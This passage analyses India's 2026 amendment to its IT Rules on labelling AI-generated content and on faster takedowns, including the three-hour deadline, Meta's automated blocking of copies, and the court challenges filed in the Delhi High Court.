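The rules exclude three kinds of work, all subject to conditions. The first is routine editing in good faith, as long as it does not materially change what the content means. ThePrint (2026) lists some of the ministry's examples, including removing background noise, steadying a shaky video and correcting its colour balance. This exception exempts the holiday photograph, which would otherwise meet all four conditions.

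Another exception covers documents, presentations, research outputs and educational or training materials prepared in good faith, unless the result is a false document, such as a fake certificate. The last exception covers changes that only improve accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability, such as subtitles or audio description for blind viewers.

Read literally, the exception for education might let a teacher make a lifelike AI video of a historical speech for a lesson without labelling it. Pupils would know what they were watching, but a stranger who found a copy online would see a realistic video with no label.

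### Labels, metadata and checks

The amendment divides synthetic content into what companies must block and what they must label. Adding a label does not make prohibited content lawful. This content includes child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, forged documents, help with obtaining explosives or weapons, and deceptive false depictions of real people or events.

Everything else that meets the definition must have a label that people can easily notice. Images and video need a visible notice, and audio needs a spoken one at the start. The company chooses the size and wording.

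Where technically feasible, the company must also embed permanent provenance metadata or a similar marker, including an identifier that shows whose tool made or altered the content. In March 2024 the ministry had asked for a label or metadata, but it now requires the label even when metadata isn't feasible. Companies may not let users remove the label or the metadata. A copy of the FAQs in I4C's *IT Act & Rules* lists "remove watermark" and "export without metadata" as examples of prohibited options.

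Without a fixed size, "prominent" is open to interpretation, and within weeks the ministry tried to tighten the requirement. ThePrint reported that in April 2026 it proposed that the label stay clearly visible "throughout the duration of the content". A notice shown only in a video's opening seconds would no longer have been enough. The ministry added this proposal late to a wider package of amendments and gave the public until 7 May to comment. In August, Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that the ministry might separately bring in another proposed rule requiring platforms to follow its advisories.

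Only significant social media intermediaries, meaning platforms with more than five million registered users in India, must ask users to declare whether their content is synthetic and then verify the answer. According to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a page on a government information portal, they must do both before publishing anything, using reasonable technical measures for the verification. If either the user or the check identifies the content as synthetic, the platform must label it.

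A platform that knowingly permits or promotes synthetic content in breach of the rules, or knowingly fails to act on it, is treated as having failed in its duties and loses safe harbour. The amendment does not define "knowingly" or make clear whether a platform acting in good faith could lose its protection because its software missed a fake. Nishith Desai Associates expects that cautious platforms will therefore label too much content, until users stop noticing the labels.

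Kumar (2026), in *The Regulation of Synthetic Media in India*, writes that requiring a person to attach a government-mandated statement to a video could be challenged on constitutional grounds as compelled speech, but thinks courts may accept labels as a form of consumer protection. Permanent identifiers also raise privacy questions. The privacy objection seems stronger, at least for satirists. A short notice that a clip is AI-made does little to spoil a joke, but a marker that helps the police find the joke's author could stop someone from making it. The risk depends on what the marker identifies, since naming only the tool reveals much less than also naming the user's account.

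### A face-swapped video, step by step

Suppose a comedian uses an online AI app to put a famous cricketer's face on her own body in a dance video. The result looks real, and she posts it on a platform with tens of millions of Indian users.

1. **Before she makes it.** The company behind the app must have warned its users about the penalties for unlawful synthetic content. It must also take reasonable technical steps to block such content, so its software has to judge whether this swap is a deceptive portrayal of the cricketer. If the software decides that it is, the app should refuse to make the video.
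2. **When the app produces the video.** The company must put a visible label on it. If feasible, it must also embed metadata that identifies the app.
3. **When she uploads it.** The platform must ask her whether the video is synthetic. The FAQs suggest a simple question, "AI-generated: Yes/No".
4. **Before the video appears.** The platform must check her answer, for example by reading the metadata or running detection software. If she answered "No" and the metadata identifies the app, the platform should treat the video as synthetic anyway.
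5. **When the video appears.** The platform must show a prominent label of its own. It must not let anyone strip out the label or the metadata, which will be awkward for services that routinely delete metadata when they process uploads.
6. **If the cricketer complains.** The label is no defence against a complaint of impersonation. If the complaint is valid, the platform has two hours to take the video down.

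The first step is probably the hardest, because the app has to classify a file before anyone has posted it. The same file could be a joke on the comedian's page or a fraud in an advertisement for a betting site, and software that checks only the face and the footage cannot determine which it will be.

The later steps depend heavily on the metadata. If the comedian records her screen while the video plays, crops out the label and answers "No", the platform can rely only on its detection software. If that fails, viewers see an unlabelled fake. If she had used an open-source model on her own computer, there would have been no app company to carry out the first two steps.

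She would face fairly limited consequences under the rules themselves. The platform could remove the video and suspend her account, and in some cases it might have to disclose her identity to the cricketer. She could be prosecuted only if the video also broke another law.

### Compared with what Modi asked for

In 2023 Modi made his request to a single AI developer. The 2026 rules divide the work among the tool's provider, the platform and the user, and give the platform the most to do. *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026), a newspaper explainer reproduced by LexisNexis, describes the amendment as requiring both users and platforms to label AI content. That overstates the user's part, which is only to answer truthfully a question that the rules require the platform to ask.

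The developer's duty is close to the one in Modi's cigarette comparison, in which the manufacturer prints the warning. But the penalty, loss of safe harbour, works less well on developers than on platforms. Safe harbour covers only other people's content, so an AI company whose own model produced a video may not have it, and would then have little to lose by ignoring the duty. The company could also argue that it is not an intermediary. A social media platform has far more to lose, because it is an intermediary and hosts content made by its users.

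The rules require a label on a realistic picture of a person made with ChatGPT, but not on ChatGPT's written answers.

The notice is also milder than Modi's "This is a deepfake". The rules don't prescribe its wording, and a label such as "AI-generated" would show how a video was made without warning viewers that it might mislead. The notice is milder partly because the ministry prohibited deceptive deepfakes, the kind that had worried Modi, so in principle only content that people may lawfully share is labelled.

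It is hard to say how much of this the Prime Minister caused. According to Nishith Desai Associates, the FAQs attribute the amendment to rapid advances in AI that made realistic fakes much easier to produce. The wording goes back through the October draft to the March 2024 advisory, which the ministry wrote after a dispute over Google's chatbot. As far as the published record shows, Modi was the first in his government to call publicly for labels, and he may well have made it easier for officials to take up the idea. The widespread use of AI tools by 2025 would probably have led to a similar rule anyway, as it had in Europe and California.

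### From cigarettes to nutrition labels

Modi returned to the subject on 19 February 2026, the day before the rules took effect, when he addressed the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In the text published by PMIndia, he said that deepfakes were "destabilizing open societies". He said digital content should have "authenticity labels", just as food has nutrition labels so that people know what they are consuming. He called for global standards and did not mention the Indian rules.

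The new comparison fits the rules better than the one with cigarettes, because a nutrition label informs people without telling them that the product is dangerous. It is still inexact, because packaged food generally carries a nutrition label whether or not it is healthy, while the Indian rules require labels only on synthetic content. Modi wanted people to be able to tell what is real as well as what is AI-generated, but viewers have to guess whether an unlabelled video is real or is synthetic and missing its label. He also spoke of the growing volume of AI-written text, which his government had just left out of the rules.

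He did cite the rules in an article for The Jerusalem Post, which his website republished on 22 February as narendramodi.in's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). After repeating the comparison with food, he urged countries to agree on shared standards for watermarking and for verifying sources, and wrote that India had "already taken a step in this direction" by making clear labels a legal requirement. He was right to call the law a step rather than a finished model, because the amendment leaves each company to choose its own technical marker. A platform in India can check a video's metadata only if its software can read the format chosen by the toolmaker, which is often in another country.

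## Enforcement, removals and court cases in 2026

The February 2026 amendment also required platforms to remove content faster. By the end of the year, most of the public argument about it was over two removal provisions: a three-hour deadline for obeying official notices and a duty to block copies of removed content. Both provisions also apply to content not made with AI.

### The three-hour deadline

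Under Rule 3(1)(d), a platform must take down unlawful information once a court orders it to or an authorised official notifies it. The amendment cut the time allowed from 36 hours to three. In an example from the ministry's FAQs, which I4C reproduces, a platform that receives a notice about a deceptive synthetic video at 11 am must comply by 2 pm. *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (Hairsine, 2026), published the day after the ministry issued the rules, reported that the deadline covers anything illegal under Indian law, not only synthetic content. The three-hour limit took effect on 20 February 2026, though some reports that August described it as a proposal.

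The ministry shortened the deadlines for complaints at the same time:

| Who asks for removal | What the content is | Old limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court or an authorised official | Unlawful information | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| The person shown, or someone acting for them | Nudity, sexual acts or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Any user | Most of the categories in Rule 3(1)(b) | 72 hours | 36 hours |

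The number of officials who can send such notices had already grown. Vengattil and Kalra (2026) report in *What is Modi's automated takedown law* that for years only the courts and the IT and broadcasting ministries could order removals, and only on narrow grounds such as national security. In 2023 the government let central and state agencies, including the police, send notices about content barred under any law. A year later it opened Sahyog, a website that passes these notices to platforms. Elon Musk's X calls Sahyog a "censorship portal" and has been challenging it in court.

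The power has some limits. The notice must give reasons, and the officer must hold at least the rank of deputy inspector general. The government's Digital India website describes further changes to Rule 3(1)(d) from November 2025 as safeguards to keep removals transparent and proportionate.

### Blocking exact copies

Rule 4(4) applies only to the largest platforms. Under the 2021 version, available on the legal database Indian Kanoon, these platforms "shall endeavour" to use automated tools to find depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and exact copies of content they had already removed under Rule 3(1)(d). The 2026 version drops "endeavour" and makes the tools compulsory. It also requires "appropriate human oversight" and regular checks of the tools for accuracy and bias.

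If a police officer sends Instagram a notice about one video, Instagram must block it within three hours. Its software must then find and block every exact copy, including those uploaded later, without a further notice. One notice can therefore remove thousands of posts by people the officer never considered.

A platform risks losing its safe harbour if it misses a copy but, according to the FAQs, keeps it when removing content in compliance with the rules, even if it uses automated tools. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to remove anything that looks like a match.

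"Exactly identical" is also hard to apply. Re-saving or slightly cropping a video changes the file, so software that requires a perfect match is easy to evade. Software that tolerates small differences catches more copies, but also more posts that merely resemble the original.

### Labels in practice

There is much less evidence about labelling. In early August 2026 the ministry summoned senior Meta executives for two days of talks. *Meta faces India scrutiny over takedown of Modi post, CSAM ads* (Patel, 2026) reports that Meta had briefly removed a Facebook post by Modi and had allegedly carried advertisements for child sexual abuse material. By 10 August AI content was also at issue. *India warns Meta to curb AI-generated content or face enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) describes Meta as the immediate target of growing pressure on platforms to police such content.

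The same week, Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, told the lower house of Parliament that labels and traceable metadata help users recognise AI-made material and avoid deception. He also listed projects to improve detection, including one at the engineering institute IIT Kharagpur to spot fake voices in real time. He included synthetic text among the dangers, although the labelling rules do not cover it. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) gives no figures from him on how often platforms label AI content.

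In September 2026 a very popular AI video on Instagram showed V. D. Satheesan, the chief minister of Keralam, the southern state long known in English as Kerala, leading electricity board employees in an energetic dance. The original post, by an account called AI Kavala, had an AI disclaimer and described the video as entertainment, according to Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* (2026). The video was a joke about the state's power shortage at the time. It passed five million views within hours, and later reports put the total above ten million. Satheesan said he was "stunned and shocked", but joked that he danced better than the film star Mohanlal.

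The magazine thought it was unclear whether the video was illegal. It was labelled satire about a public issue and did not ask viewers for money, but India has no single law on cloning a person's face, voice and movements without permission. Unlike the animated dance clips of the 2024 election, the video looked realistic enough that it probably needed a label under the February rules. But a comedian who wants people to get the joke has little reason to hide the use of AI, so the case is little evidence of how well platforms catch uploaders who lie. Meta's published figures do not measure this either, because they count restrictions, not labels.

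In October 2026, Modi called for international cooperation against deepfakes and cyber fraud. Such cooperation could help with fraudsters and toolmakers abroad, whom the Indian rules reach only through the platforms.

### Meta's 5.44 million restrictions

Meta restricted access to 5.44 million items on Facebook and Instagram in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months, according to company disclosures reported by Vengattil and Kalra. Restricted items are hidden from users in India but stay up elsewhere. *Blocked, never told why*, by Surya and Usmani, puts the total for the first half of 2025 at about 28,000.

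Meta attributes the increase to software that blocks "100% identical copies", as Indian law requires, rather than to more frequent legal requests. Government figures support the first part of that explanation. Business Today (2026) reported that the government's fact-check unit counted nearly 300,000 web addresses that authorities had sent to platforms for removal between March and July. Even if all of them had been on Facebook or Instagram, Meta would have restricted about 18 items for each. The periods do not match exactly, but copies must account for most of the total.

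The second part is more doubtful, because requests also seem to have risen sharply. Google received requests covering more than 65,000 pieces of content in India in the first half of 2026, its highest number ever. Iyer (2026), in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*, reports nearly 200,000 removal orders between March and July, compared with 2,300 in the year to October 2025, though these counts may not cover the same kinds of order. Mathrubhumi attributes a similar number, for Instagram, Facebook and YouTube, to the central government. That attribution is hard to reconcile with the fact-check unit's own breakdown, in which the states sent 82 per cent of the total.

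Meta's transparency page, *India*, attributes over 22,000 of the items the company restricted in the second half of 2025 to court orders about AI-generated content on local politicians, more than half of the total for those six months. *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* (Fathima Zahra H, 2026) reports that the material affected in the first half of 2026 included AI-made depictions of public figures, but also online gaming, threats to India's sovereignty, harassment of women and communal hostility. Without a breakdown, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 5.44 million items were deepfakes.

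Only Indonesia had more, with 20.6 million restrictions, and Meta says over 20 million of those concerned gambling. India's restrictions are more political, so mistakes there are more likely to affect public debate.

On 20 August the government's fact-check unit called an article misleading for claiming that Meta had automated its blocking to meet the three-hour deadline and that blocks had surged during protests in Delhi, according to News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026). Meta has confirmed that it blocks copies automatically, which Rule 4(4) requires regardless of the deadline. Iyer adds that Meta has reportedly connected its systems to Sahyog, so that the original notices also take effect without an employee reading them. The published totals cannot show whether this is true.

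### Protest posts and news reports

Many of the disputed restrictions had no obvious connection with deepfakes. Instagram made the Cockroach Janta Party's account temporarily unavailable in India after a protest on 20 July, citing a "legal request". The party is a satirical youth movement that took its name from a remark by India's Chief Justice about the unemployed. In August, Alt News found notices on opposition parties' posts stating that they had been restricted automatically.

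In October the movement held another large protest in Delhi. The next day Instagram restricted a reel, viewed more than 11 million times, in which police tried to detain a woman who was clinging to a pole. By mid-October the Software Freedom Law Center, a digital rights group, had documented over 200 removals connected with the protests. Journalists lost posts on other subjects too. In *Video report on land earmarked for a data centre disappears from Instagram*, the press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) described how an environmental news group lost a report after a government order, and objected that the group had received no justification and had no chance to challenge it.

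### The petitions in the Delhi High Court

Two petitions ask the Delhi High Court to review Rule 4(4). LiveLaw, a legal news website, went to court after Instagram restricted two of its reels about Supreme Court proceedings. It wants the reels restored and is also challenging the rule itself. On 19 November 2026, the High Court issued notice, asking the other side to respond (LiveLaw, 2026).

Manu Jain, social media head of the Indian Youth Congress, the Congress party's youth wing, filed the other petition on 25 November against Meta, the IT ministry and the home ministry. He submitted notices that party members had received between 29 September and 23 November. The blocked posts included birthday wishes between party workers, a wedding invitation to the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi, tributes to a former prime minister and material on Gandhi's lecture at the University of Chicago. *Youth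 Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* (Jha, 2026) quotes Jain's claim that the posts had only Gandhi's photograph or name in common. Jain concludes that Meta uses these as keywords.

That is possible, but the pattern is weak evidence for it, since Congress workers probably include Gandhi in a large share of their posts. The software may instead have matched a photograph that also appeared in a post an official had ordered removed. Meta would then have blocked a birthday greeting because of one picture in it, which is hard to describe as blocking an exact copy of a post. Meta blocked and restored the University of Chicago post on the same day, which looks more like correcting a mistake than applying a deliberate rule about Gandhi. Jain has asked the court to make Meta and the government produce the orders or keyword criteria behind the restrictions, which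 could settle the question.

Jain's legal argument, which does not depend on the keywords, is that Rule 4(4) allows blocking without adequate safeguards and goes beyond what the IT Act permits. Section 69A of the Act gives the government an express power to block content. The Supreme Court upheld that power in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015) because it was confined to narrow grounds and came with safeguards, including written reasons and an opportunity for the affected speaker to be heard. Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, similarly describes the notices under Rule 3(1)(d) as a parallel system outside those limits.

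The government could answer that Rule 4(4) only sets a condition for safe harbour, so a platform may leave a post up and defend it in court. This argument is formally correct but not very persuasive, because a company would have to risk its immunity to protect a stranger's post.

Jain is also challenging two advisories that the ministry issued on 8 and 10 October, around the time of the Delhi protest. According to Webindia123's *Youth Congress leader moves Delhi HC against IT rules provision*, the advisories ask platforms to be more diligent about misleading and unlawful content and to review their ranking and recommendation systems, particularly when public order is at risk.

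Meta opposed Jain's petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned the case until 18 January 2027. At a private meeting with Congress, Meta had said it was neutral between parties and only following Indian law. It has called the matching system an "unprecedented" technical effort that it is still refining. The BJP has not commented on the lawsuit but has called Congress's protests at Meta's offices vandalism.

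A recent ruling may make it harder for the petitioners to get their posts back. In a case brought by Sarthak Bhagat, Justice Amit Mahajan of the same court held that a user cannot make Meta restore an Instagram account through a writ petition, the procedure for challenging public authorities. He found that Instagram does not perform a public function, so the user has to bring a civil suit (Jha, 2026, *Instagram account block by Meta has to be challenged*). The challenge to Rule 4(4) should be less exposed to this objection, because the government made the rule.

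### What users are told

People whose posts are removed often learn little about why. The notices in Jain's petition mention an automated system and the IT Rules, but no order or reason. The Software Freedom Law Center (SFLC.in) complained in a letter to Meta that several users had received little or no explanation. Meta tells users in most countries which authority asked for a restriction, but it lists India among seven exceptions, which it attributes mainly to legal obligations and regulatory considerations.

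In October 2026 a High Court held that telling affected users about a takedown is essential to natural justice, the principle that people should have a fair chance to answer a decision against them. The rules did not require such notice, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026).

The ministry then issued an advisory, reported on 2 December, calling on platforms to share government takedown notices with the users concerned and to explain the action taken and the alleged violation. The advisory does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A (Hindustan Times, *Tell users about takedown notices*, 2026) and is not binding in itself. Officials do not send notices about the millions of copies that software blocks, so for these a platform would have to pass on the notice about the original post.

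### Speed and free speech

The government says it shortened the deadline to speed up action against unlawful content. The Keralam video, a harmless joke, reached five million views within hours. A fabricated video of one community attacking another could spread as quickly during a riot, and under the old 36-hour limit a platform could have left it up until most of the damage was done. There is also a good case for blocking copies, because a woman who has had a fake intimate video taken down should not have to find and report every new upload, and an identical file usually raises no new question about whether it is lawful.

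The government can also point to the size of the platforms, as its fact-check unit did when it compared the nearly 300,000 addresses with Meta's roughly 600 million users in India. Most of the notices came from state authorities, and parties other than the BJP govern some states, so the figures alone do not show a campaign directed by Modi. They also do not show which states sent the notices or how many concerned political speech.

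The free-speech objection is mainly about who decides what is removed, and what happens when that person is wrong. The Internet Freedom Foundation summarized it as "censorship by automation is still censorship". A police officer can demand the removal of a video that shows police misconduct. The three-hour deadline leaves a platform little time to examine the demand, especially at night, and the person who posted the video gets no hearing first. Automatic matching then extends any mistake to every copy. A later appeal may restore the post, but footage of a protest is worth much less once the protest is over.

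Fast removal is easiest to justify for deepfakes that impersonate or undress someone, but the person shown can already have those removed within two hours by complaining. The three-hour rule matters most when an official objects and no victim has complained. Some of those cases are urgent, such as a fake video that could start a riot. Others involve criticism of the government, and platforms have the same three hours to act on them.

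Removing copies raises a similar problem, because a political clip that is unlawful in one post may be legitimate evidence in a news report or fact-check, whereas a fake intimate video does harm wherever someone posts it. The government could keep the short deadline for urgent cases and still require platforms to notify every affected user, with a quick independent review of the original order. If the reviewer found the order wrong, the platform would have to restore the copies too.
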